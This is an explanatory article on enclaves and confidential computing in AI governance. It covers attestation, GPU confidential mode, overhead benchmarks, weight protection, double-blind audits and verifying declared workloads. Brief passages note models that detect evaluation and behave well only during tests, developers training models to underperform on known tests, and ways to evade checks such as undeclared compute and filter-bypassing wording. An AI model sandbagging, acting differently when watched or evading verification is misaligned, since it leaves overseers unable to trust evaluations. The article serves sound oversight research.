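# Trusted execution environments and confidential computing in AI governance

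## How an enclave protects a computation and proves what is running

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Running software inside enclaves is called confidential computing. It is meant to protect data while the processor is using them, which ordinary encryption does not do. Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor must decrypt data before it can work on them, and whoever runs the machine can normally read the decrypted copy in memory. A hospital that rents a cloud server to analyse patient records must therefore trust the cloud provider not to read them.

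Chip makers built enclaves for customers like that hospital, but researchers in AI governance want them for three other jobs. A developer could use enclaves to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that even a thief or cloud provider with full control of the server could not copy them. An outside auditor could test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. And a data centre could prove to a regulator or treaty partner which workloads its chips ran. Guarding weights depends on the enclave's secrecy, while proving a workload depends on its ability to sign a statement of what software it loaded.

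### From power-on to a signed report

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a guide written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a server starts. The chip first runs a small program stored permanently in its silicon. That program loads the firmware, which loads a bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system. On a cloud server, a program called the hypervisor also divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. In a standard set-up, the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine, so it can read all of it.

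An enclave protects a program's memory from the rest of the server in two ways. First, the processor blocks any outside request to read or write that memory, which is called memory isolation. Second, the processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, because most of a server's memory sits on separate chips and someone could tap the wires in between. The hardware generates the encryption key, and no software can read it. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it gets only ciphertext if it reads the enclave's memory. It can also observe which addresses the program accesses and when, an unintended signal known as a side channel.

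Secrecy is of little use to a distant customer who cannot tell whether the enclave is running the right program, or whether there is an enclave at all. Measurement deals with the first worry. As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes, and folds it into a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component)

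Software can add to this record but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. A modified bootloader therefore cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded, because every later value of the record depends on that evidence.

Attestation gives the customer the measurement in a form the operator cannot forge. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret into each chip, and that secret is used to certify a signing key. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps on Intel's current server processors. The protected virtual machine requests a report of its measurements from a trusted Intel module, then passes the report to a separate enclave on the same host, which signs it. The remote party receives the signed report and checks that the signature leads through a chain of certificates to Intel's root key and that the measurement matches the software it expected. It sends secrets,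 such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, only after both checks succeed.

Without the certificates linking the signing key to the vendor, as Gloria Z points out, a report shows only that some key signed some hash. Every attestation therefore depends on trust in the vendor's root key. A measurement also identifies a program but does not show what the program does. An enclave running software that forwards every user's data to another server will still attest to that software accurately, so the customer is protected only if someone has read the code and knows which hash belongs to it.

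### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's older enclave design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Engineers call a virtual machine protected this way a confidential virtual machine.

Choosing between SGX and TDX means trading convenience against the amount of software one has to trust. SGX originally required developers to split their programs by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Compatibility layers now do most of that work, though Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, still found complex workloads awkward to run. TDX runs ordinary Linux software unmodified, but the customer must trust the whole guest operating system and everyone with privileges inside it. Schambach and colleagues point out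 that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to manage applications, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read what is there. Their remedy is a second round of attestation inside the virtual machine, which releases keys only to the measured application.

On a single processor, SGX and TDX are too close in speed for that to decide between them. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the language model Llama 2 on Intel servers without GPUs and compared each enclave with the bare machine. SGX reduced throughput by about 5 to 6% and TDX by about 6 to 11%, though some of TDX's loss came from using a virtual machine. When the model ran across two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24% and SGX's went as high as 230%, mainly because SGX handles memory attached to two processors badly. Large AI models need the virtual-machine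 kind of enclave in any case, because NVIDIA's GPUs work only with that kind.

### Extending the enclave to a GPU

GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI, so an enclave that covered only the CPU would leave the weights exposed as soon as the model ran. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how it works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the rest by modifying the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and watching the traffic.

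The GPU cannot protect a computation alone, because a driver on the CPU configures it, loads the model into it and sends it every piece of work. All the sensitive code and data pass through CPU memory first. If the operator could read that memory, encryption on the GPU would not keep them secret. The H100 therefore needs its driver to run inside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, built on TDX or SEV-SNP.

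At start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and it then restricts the host's access. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally reads and sets the GPU's controls, and found that 99.78% of the addresses returned zero with confidential mode on. The driver next sets up a shared secret with the GPU System Processor, a small controller that handles start-up and manages the GPU's resources. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others can read their messages. From this secret they derive 44 keys, including separate keys for commands, error reports and each direction of data transfer.

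The link between CPU and GPU, called PCIe, is treated as untrusted. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, and the host cannot access the protected region of the GPU's memory, so data passes through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that the host can also read. To send a block of weights, the driver encrypts it with a session key and writes the ciphertext into the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Results return by the same process in reverse. Both ends also count messages and include the count in the encryption, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker replays it. Some of the bookkeeping around these transfers remains in plain text, a weakness covered with others in the later discussion of attacks.

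Before any of this carries real data, a verifier inside the virtual machine checks the GPU in four steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates running from the GPU's signing key, through an identity key fused into that particular chip, to NVIDIA's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
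3. It sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report that includes it, which rules out an old report.
4. It compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version.

The GPU derives its signing key partly from the firmware measurements, so different firmware produces a different key. If everything matches, the user switches the GPU to a ready state and work can begin. The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration. The measurement of the confidential virtual machine identifies the AI program, so anyone who wants to know what ran needs both reports.

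The H100 leaves data unencrypted in two places: the GPU's own memory and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the design relies on it being hard to reach. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe inside, which would likely destroy the chip.

The next generation, Blackwell, closes the second gap with dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. It is less clear whether it closes the first. Chrapek and colleagues say the B100, a Blackwell chip, has encrypted on-package memory, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's own white paper, does not make that claim. It does describe a replacement for the staging buffer, in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly over an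 encrypted link. This needs matching support in the CPU, the drivers and the operating system, and as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both generations still used the buffer.

### Several GPUs in one server

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so confidential computing is of little use in governing them unless it works across several. It now does, although the first H100 software did not support this. Some of the governance literature still describes the old limit as current. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls scale the central limitation, on the ground that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support multi-GPU workloads.

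For servers with eight H100s or eight H200s (a later Hopper chip), NVIDIA has released a mode that assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list the same configurations as supported. The mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, and a customer cannot take only some of the eight GPUs.

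Multi-GPU support in confidential mode took longer to arrive on Blackwell. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) allowed only one B200 per virtual machine, although the white paper of the same month already described eight. A later driver added the feature. A user reported eight B200s working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the newer B300. Asad and Grunseid (2026) have since run a 229-billion-parameter model across eight B200s in confidential mode, as reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

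Confidential computing on GPUs is now limited to a single server rather than a single GPU, but this still constrains training. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, which normally exchange data through a direct path from network card to GPU memory. The August 2025 notes list that path as incompatible with confidential mode. Data must go through the CPU instead, at a rate that Chrapek and colleagues put at about 3 gigabytes a second on H100 systems, compared with 40 without protection. NVIDIA's response is to protect a larger unit. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain. The rack, whose announcement VentureBeat dates to the CES trade show of 2026, is still only a small part of a training cluster.

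### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from transferring data and commands between the CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, have measured these transfers in the most detail.

Confidential mode slows bulk data transfers the most. Transfers to a B200 ran at about 52 gigabytes a second without protection and at between 3.5 and 10 in confidential mode, depending on the test. A server that loads a model once and keeps it in GPU memory has this delay only at the start, but one that keeps changing models has it at every change. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports this repeated delay in a test where a single H100 swapped three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in and out.

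Once the weights are in place, small crossings dominate. A GPU works through a long series of small jobs, and the CPU submits each one over an encrypted channel. A submission took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A language model writes one token (roughly a word or part of a word) per step, so the added time comes to about

extra time per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

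With 185 submissions per step, the expected delay is 2.2 milliseconds per step. In a real run of Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds, raising the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Recording the whole series of operations once and submitting it as a single job reduces this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the time per step in confidential mode from 2.4 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

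A second small transfer between the GPU and CPU happens after each step, when the CPU reads back the new token. Ordinary serving software starts the next step during this copy, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait until the copy finishes. A software patch keeps the copy from blocking the next step and recovers nearly all the lost time.

These details explain why published figures for the same technology differ so much. The table gives the share of throughput lost when confidential mode is on. It includes results from a July 2026 Mozilla benchmark, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which tested two models on a rented Google Cloud server.

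| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models swapped in and out | 31–41% |
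| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 63% falling to 35% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, tuned software | about 3% |
| NVIDIA (vendor) | B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

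The Mozilla figures here are lower than the 17.7% and 21.1% in the paper's abstract because Wang and colleagues divided the difference by the confidential speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. The row for swapped models uses the same conversion. Users in the Mozilla test also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping 15 to 25% extra capacity in reserve. Their result is consistent with the small-crossings explanation but cannot confirm it, because they did not trace where the time went.

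Companies with a commercial interest in the results reported the low figures for Blackwell, using software tuned for the purpose. The independent tests all used Hopper chips. An operator who only switches on confidential mode will probably see a performance loss in the teens of percent or worse, and one who also patches the serving software might keep it to single digits.

Using several GPUs adds overhead that patches do not remove. Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces its bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and the resulting slowdown depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. In the eight-GPU test, the performance loss was about 3% for long answers but 14% for short ones, where processing the prompt makes up more of the work. Training requires constant exchange between GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13% when training on a single eight-GPU server.

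## Keeping model weights secret in use and during outside audits

A developer can keep an encrypted copy of its weights almost anywhere, even on a cloud provider's disks, as long as nobody else gets the key. The key still has to reach the server that runs the model, and attestation protects that step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the exchange. The enclave starts with no secrets, only a general program for loading and running models. It generates a new public and private key pair, and the chip signs an attestation report that includes the public key. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the report against its list of approved software. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so no other machine can decrypt the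 weights.

An auditor can send confidential test questions into an enclave in the same way, so one mechanism can both prevent theft and allow outside testing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated how secure hardware could let a developer keep control of a model running on someone else's machine.

### Guarding weights against theft

The best-known case for using enclaves this way is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. It defines five levels of security, and RAND recommends the top two, SL4 and SL5, for models with dangerous capabilities. These two levels should withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nation states. At both levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where the technology is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list RAND's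 conditions for its use: the enclave must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stay there, and the enclave's code must be specified, audited and signed beforehand. Physical attack is a serious problem for current enclaves, as a later section explains.

Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), co-wrote the RAND report. The company describes its paper, written with Anthropic, as a fuller design for what RAND had outlined briefly. Much of that design depends on where the key service is placed.

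The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already accept attestation reports. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and get permission to decrypt them. The cloud provider could do the same. A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but it must build a secure service, expose it to an outside network and write its own code for checking attestations, which is easy to get wrong. Only a key service inside the enclave meets RAND's condition. Such a service is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down. One workaround is to keep an enclave running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory.

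Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker already controls everything outside the enclave, and they list several ways the attacker might still reach the weights. Someone who breaks into the computers where engineers build the enclave program can add code that leaks the weights, and the owners may approve the result without noticing. Reproducible builds guard against this by letting each party compile the source code and check that it gets an identical file.

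An attacker may also run an old version of an approved program. If engineers replace a program because of a flaw but nobody removes the old hash from the key service's list, the attacker can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Even encrypted weights are worth stealing, since a thief can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

The design covers only inference, when a finished model is run. During training and in backups, the weights may be unencrypted outside any enclave, and a thief will target the copy that is easiest to steal. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside an enclave or destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted one is ready. Some companies have begun to move parts of training into enclaves. Tinfoil (2026), which runs every model it serves in an enclave, has worked with Workshop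 Labs to measure the overhead of post-training Kimi K2-Thinking inside one.

Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Inference, two large systems that outside security firms have publicly reviewed, use attested enclaves to protect users' data rather than weights. The reviews show that implementing such systems correctly takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe.

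In one of those issues, WhatsApp's enclave loaded some configuration files after the hardware had measured it. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to make the enclave load hostile code without changing its measurement. A service that relied on that measurement to release the decryption key for model weights would then have given the key to the compromised enclave.

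### An audit that users can check later

Outside auditors usually test a proprietary model by sending it questions over the internet, which reveals the questions to the developer. The questions may then end up in training data by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the developer trains the model to underperform, or to behave safely, on those particular tests. The auditor could avoid this by running the model itself, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that many developers hesitate to grant deep access because of the security risk.

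Lawmakers have started to require outside scrutiny without settling how to provide it. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the word, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

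A group at the University of Cambridge has worked out a complete procedure. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, begin with an auditor and a regulator who agree on the test code and the questions. The audit then runs as follows:

1. A new enclave starts, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation that includes the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and questions.
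3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The test produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hash of the model and the hash of the test. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second enclave fetches the statement from the log. It hashes the weights that the developer loads and stops if they differ from the audited ones.
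6. Each answer reaches the user with a signed record of the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The user can therefore confirm that the model giving the answers is the one that earned the score, without seeing the weights or the questions. If a model with a good score gives a harmful answer, the user can take the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

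Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs. They compressed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight to fit the limited memory, then ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU running without the enclave, which cost $2.61.

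Most of that overhead comes from running without a GPU. With the same number of processor cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the plain CPU, though it needed a machine that cost twice as much to rent. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to cut the overhead to about fivefold, and the GPU overheads measured in the previous section are well below that.

An audit of a compressed model is weak evidence about the full version if the developer then sells the full version. The protocol from Schnabl and colleagues can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%, a gap they attribute to precision and a shorter context. Faster hardware would reduce the problem but not always remove it.

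The prototype also relies on Amazon both to make the enclave and to run the cloud around it. An auditor could make the result more trustworthy by repeating the test on several vendors' enclaves, so that readers could choose whose signature to believe. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and questions, and a single broken one is enough to expose them.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

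OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a similar audit on a GPU enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The test was deliberately small, with GPT-2, an old public model, standing in for Anthropic's secret models and five rows of a public biology dataset standing in for the institute's questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes to agree on the computation and run it, including 71 seconds to move the files, compute and return the result. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

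In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model from a leading developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), the participants' joint technical report, describes how they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in Google's cloud, inside a confidential virtual machine built on Intel TDX. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

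Cloud enclaves protect one customer from the machine's operator, but a double-blind evaluation must also protect two customers, the developer and the auditor, from each other. This would be simple if both could read all the code before it ran, but the developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the auditor's grading code may too. The joint report proposes letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send anything over a network. A program checks the hidden parts against the list, and nothing runs until both sides approve.

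OpenMined says that the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights and that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. According to MINT Research, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its run, and it then gave Google a confidential report. No score for the model became public, so outsiders can learn something about the method from the pilot but not how safe Gemini is.

The joint report admits that the pilot fell short of the design in three respects:

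- Gemini depended on proprietary functions that the engineers could not replace in time, so nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm its hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the attestation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but in this pilot that claim depended partly on trusting Google. Uninspected code might have copied the prompts out, or Google's service might have attested to different software. Either would have taken deliberate misconduct or a serious mistake, and there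 is no sign of one. The pilot gives good protection against prompts drifting into training data by accident, but much less against a developer determined to cheat.

Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the loss of speed, which they did not measure themselves. They found the legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost, much as in 2024. Larger models will need enclaves that span many servers, which they name as the next milestone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

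### Access to a model's internals

Prompts and answers may not be enough to test the most capable models. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators therefore need to look inside them. This access is riskier for developers because a model's internal values reveal much more about it than its answers do.

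Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a way for outside auditors to study a model's internals while its weights stay secret. A forerunner of the proposal, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), preferred evaluation on the developer's premises but called it currently unfeasible. The newer design, set out in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, puts the model in an enclave and gives the auditor a limited set of tools. The auditor can record activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it works, or change them and observe the effect. The auditor can also see which specialised parts of the model handle each token and how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. Further controls restrict and monitor everything that leaves the enclave. The paper judges that the underlying enclaves are ready for use but that the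 layer that gives auditors their tools still needs to be built and tested.

Pour Demain has tested part of this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The test used eight H200 GPUs and vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results for Tinfoil, whose platform hosted the test, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Confidential mode slowed ordinary inference by 6.7%, and inference with vllm-lens copying out activations by 33.4%.

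The difference comes from the small crossings between CPU and GPU described in the previous section. The tool has to run its own code at each layer, so it turns off the recording that normally lets the CPU submit a whole step as one job. In separate runs, turning off recording without attaching the tool caused a 33.1% slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think recording all layers except the inspected ones would recover some of the lost speed.

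Those percentages leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from the inspection tool itself. In the same runs, a job that took 0.45 seconds with recording took 1.57 seconds with the tool attached and confidential mode off. Turning on confidential mode raised that to 2.17 seconds. An auditor who can accept the tool's delay will probably accept the smaller one that confidential mode adds.

### Leaks through approved outputs, and poor tests

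An enclave stops outsiders from reading its memory, but it releases whatever the approved code puts out. Activations show how much that can give away. Many steps in a neural network multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

y = Wx

An auditor who can export both the input *x* and the output *y* = *Wx* of a linear layer can collect many such pairs and solve the resulting equations for the weights *W*. If *x* has 8,000 entries, about 8,000 independent examples are enough, apart from rounding errors. A developer therefore has to limit the number or precision of the activations that leave the enclave, and every such limit also restricts what the auditor can learn.

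Restricting outputs slows the leakage of model weights. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might extract parts of a model through its ordinary answers, which their protocol does not prevent. Test code can hide a few weights in the last digits of even a single score, so the developer needs to read that code as carefully as the auditor reads the code that runs the model.

An enclave also does not improve the test it runs. MLCommons warns that a good result on its AILuminate benchmark means only that the benchmark found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts, which are simpler than real ones, and results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. Hiding the questions stops a developer from training on them, but a model may still detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test, and the enclave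 would sign the resulting score.

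## Proving to a regulator or treaty partner which workloads ran

An attested audit covers one model and one test. A regulator or treaty partner would also want to know what else the developer did with its chips. Current rules depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the EU, the US or the UK.

A developer might want to prove, without revealing code or data, that it ran a given safety test, that a training run stayed under a compute limit, or that every user request passed through a safety filter. An attestation report can hold evidence of each. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the report contains the measurement and any data that the software inside the trusted execution environment adds, which can include a record of what the program did.

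| Claim | What the measurement must cover | What the software must add |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a safety test | The test code | Hashes of the weights and questions, and the score |
| Training stayed under a limit | The training program and whatever counts its operations | The count, hashes of the weights at the start and end, and the identity of every chip used |
| Every request passed a filter | The filter, its settings and the code that sends requests through it | Hashes of the request and the answer, for each answer |

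A claim about total compute must identify the starting weights, because otherwise a developer could build on an earlier, undeclared run. It must also identify the chips, because the total is a sum over chips and leaving one out lowers it. AI agents need more reports because they act in many steps. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising agents, signs every step of a run, including the rules the agent must follow, so that nobody can later substitute looser rules.

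### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

Cloud companies already hold some of the evidence a regulator would want. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these companies act as intermediaries between developers and governments. Three of the paper's authors, including Heim, were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Heim and colleagues thought compute providers could probably use data they already collect for billing and maintenance to estimate how much computation a customer used and to tell training from inference. In some studies, classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at sorting AI jobs by model type, although nobody in those studies was trying to disguise a job. Finer checks, such as whether a developer had run a particular test, were "not currently possible without direct access to customer code and data". Heim and colleagues hoped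 that enclaves would eventually allow such checks without that access.

Enclaves have now proved which workloads ran for small jobs, as the attested audits and the double-blind tests of Gemini show, but those trials were far smaller than a frontier training run. Meanwhile, legal support has weakened. In January 2025, a new US executive order revoked the one that Heim and colleagues had used as their case study.

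RAND's 2024 *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* examined the chips themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND found that NVIDIA's H100 already counted the operations it performed, in addition to its attestation features. RAND also warned that these features were meant for cloud customers and do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could record its own activity. A meter would count clock cycles or another sign of activity, an enclave would collect the readings, and the chip would sign them. The paper leaves open how to do this across many GPUs and suggests that the fast links between them would need their own encryption circuits. Blackwell chips now have those circuits, but confidential mode still does not extend across a training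 cluster.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious scheme, designed for treaties between rival states. Each state's data centres would issue cryptographic commitments, which are hashes that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The state would later reveal the data only inside a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Secret tests would run there, and only the results would leave.

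The commitments could come from enclaves on the chips or from separate hardware on the network. Using both would force a cheat to defeat two independent systems. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

Gloria Z distinguishes three requirements for any scheme that proves which workloads ran: each declaration must be accurate, the software must follow the agreed policy, and the declarations must cover all significant computation. Attestation helps with the first two requirements but does little for the third.

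### Accuracy: settings outside the measurement

Suppose a company declares that a server runs a certain model and logs every request. Attestation lets a regulator confirm that the declared software loaded. But the software's behaviour depends on its settings, such as start-up commands, environment variables and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). If the attested hash doesn't cover these settings, the operator can turn off the logging or load another model without changing the hash.

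Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's private AI service loaded configuration files after the attestation measurement, which could have introduced malicious code. Gloria Z, drawing on that audit, considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. The danger is greater when a regulator does the checking, because a company trying to evade a rule would have a reason to leave such a gap, whereas WhatsApp wanted its auditors to find it.

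The remedy is to measure more of the workload's software and configuration. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attestation also covers the software packages, their start-up commands and the storage attached to them. The program that runs the model starts only after the GPU has passed its own checks. Tinfoil similarly includes a configuration file in the launch measurement, and a small program enforces that file before anything else runs.

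Two models that behave differently could share a hash if the developer computes it too early in the loading process or does not specify the order of the weights.

### Policy adherence: proof that a filter ran

Even a complete measurement only identifies the software, which may not do what the policy requires. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested how far attestation can address this problem. They put an open-source safety filter in an enclave, inside a program that handles all of an AI agent's inputs and outputs. The agent loads later as secret input, so the developer does not have to reveal it. A user can ask for a signed report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the request and answer.

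Jin and colleagues simulated a cheating developer by changing the filter's code, the report or the answer, and verification caught all 210 attempts. Running in the enclave made the filter and the agent 25 to 38% slower, and producing a report took about a tenth of a second.

The filter worked much less well. Llama Guard 3, the model that checked for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in a public dataset. The enclave would still have correctly certified that the filter had run on the 46% it missed. Users can trust the filter only if its code is public, so a malicious developer could do more damage by studying the code to find wording that gets past the filter.

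In the experiment, Llama Guard and the agent's language model both ran outside the enclave on other companies' servers, so the attestation covered the code that called them but not the models themselves. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

A user can reject an answer that comes without a report, but a regulator who wants to know whether *every* request passed the filter must also find out about answers sent without one.

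### Completeness: computation that nobody declared

An attestation covers one virtual machine, not everything the chip or data centre did, so every report a regulator receives can be true while the operator also runs undeclared workloads. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine with a different model and no filter, and the first cannot detect the second because enclaves are isolated from one another. An operator could also shut down the declared machine overnight and use its GPUs for something else.

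Gloria Z gives an example of how little hidden capacity would matter. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1% of that capacity goes undeclared:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

A treaty proposed by MIRI has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the hidden capacity would reach it in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days (Gloria Z rounds this to 100).

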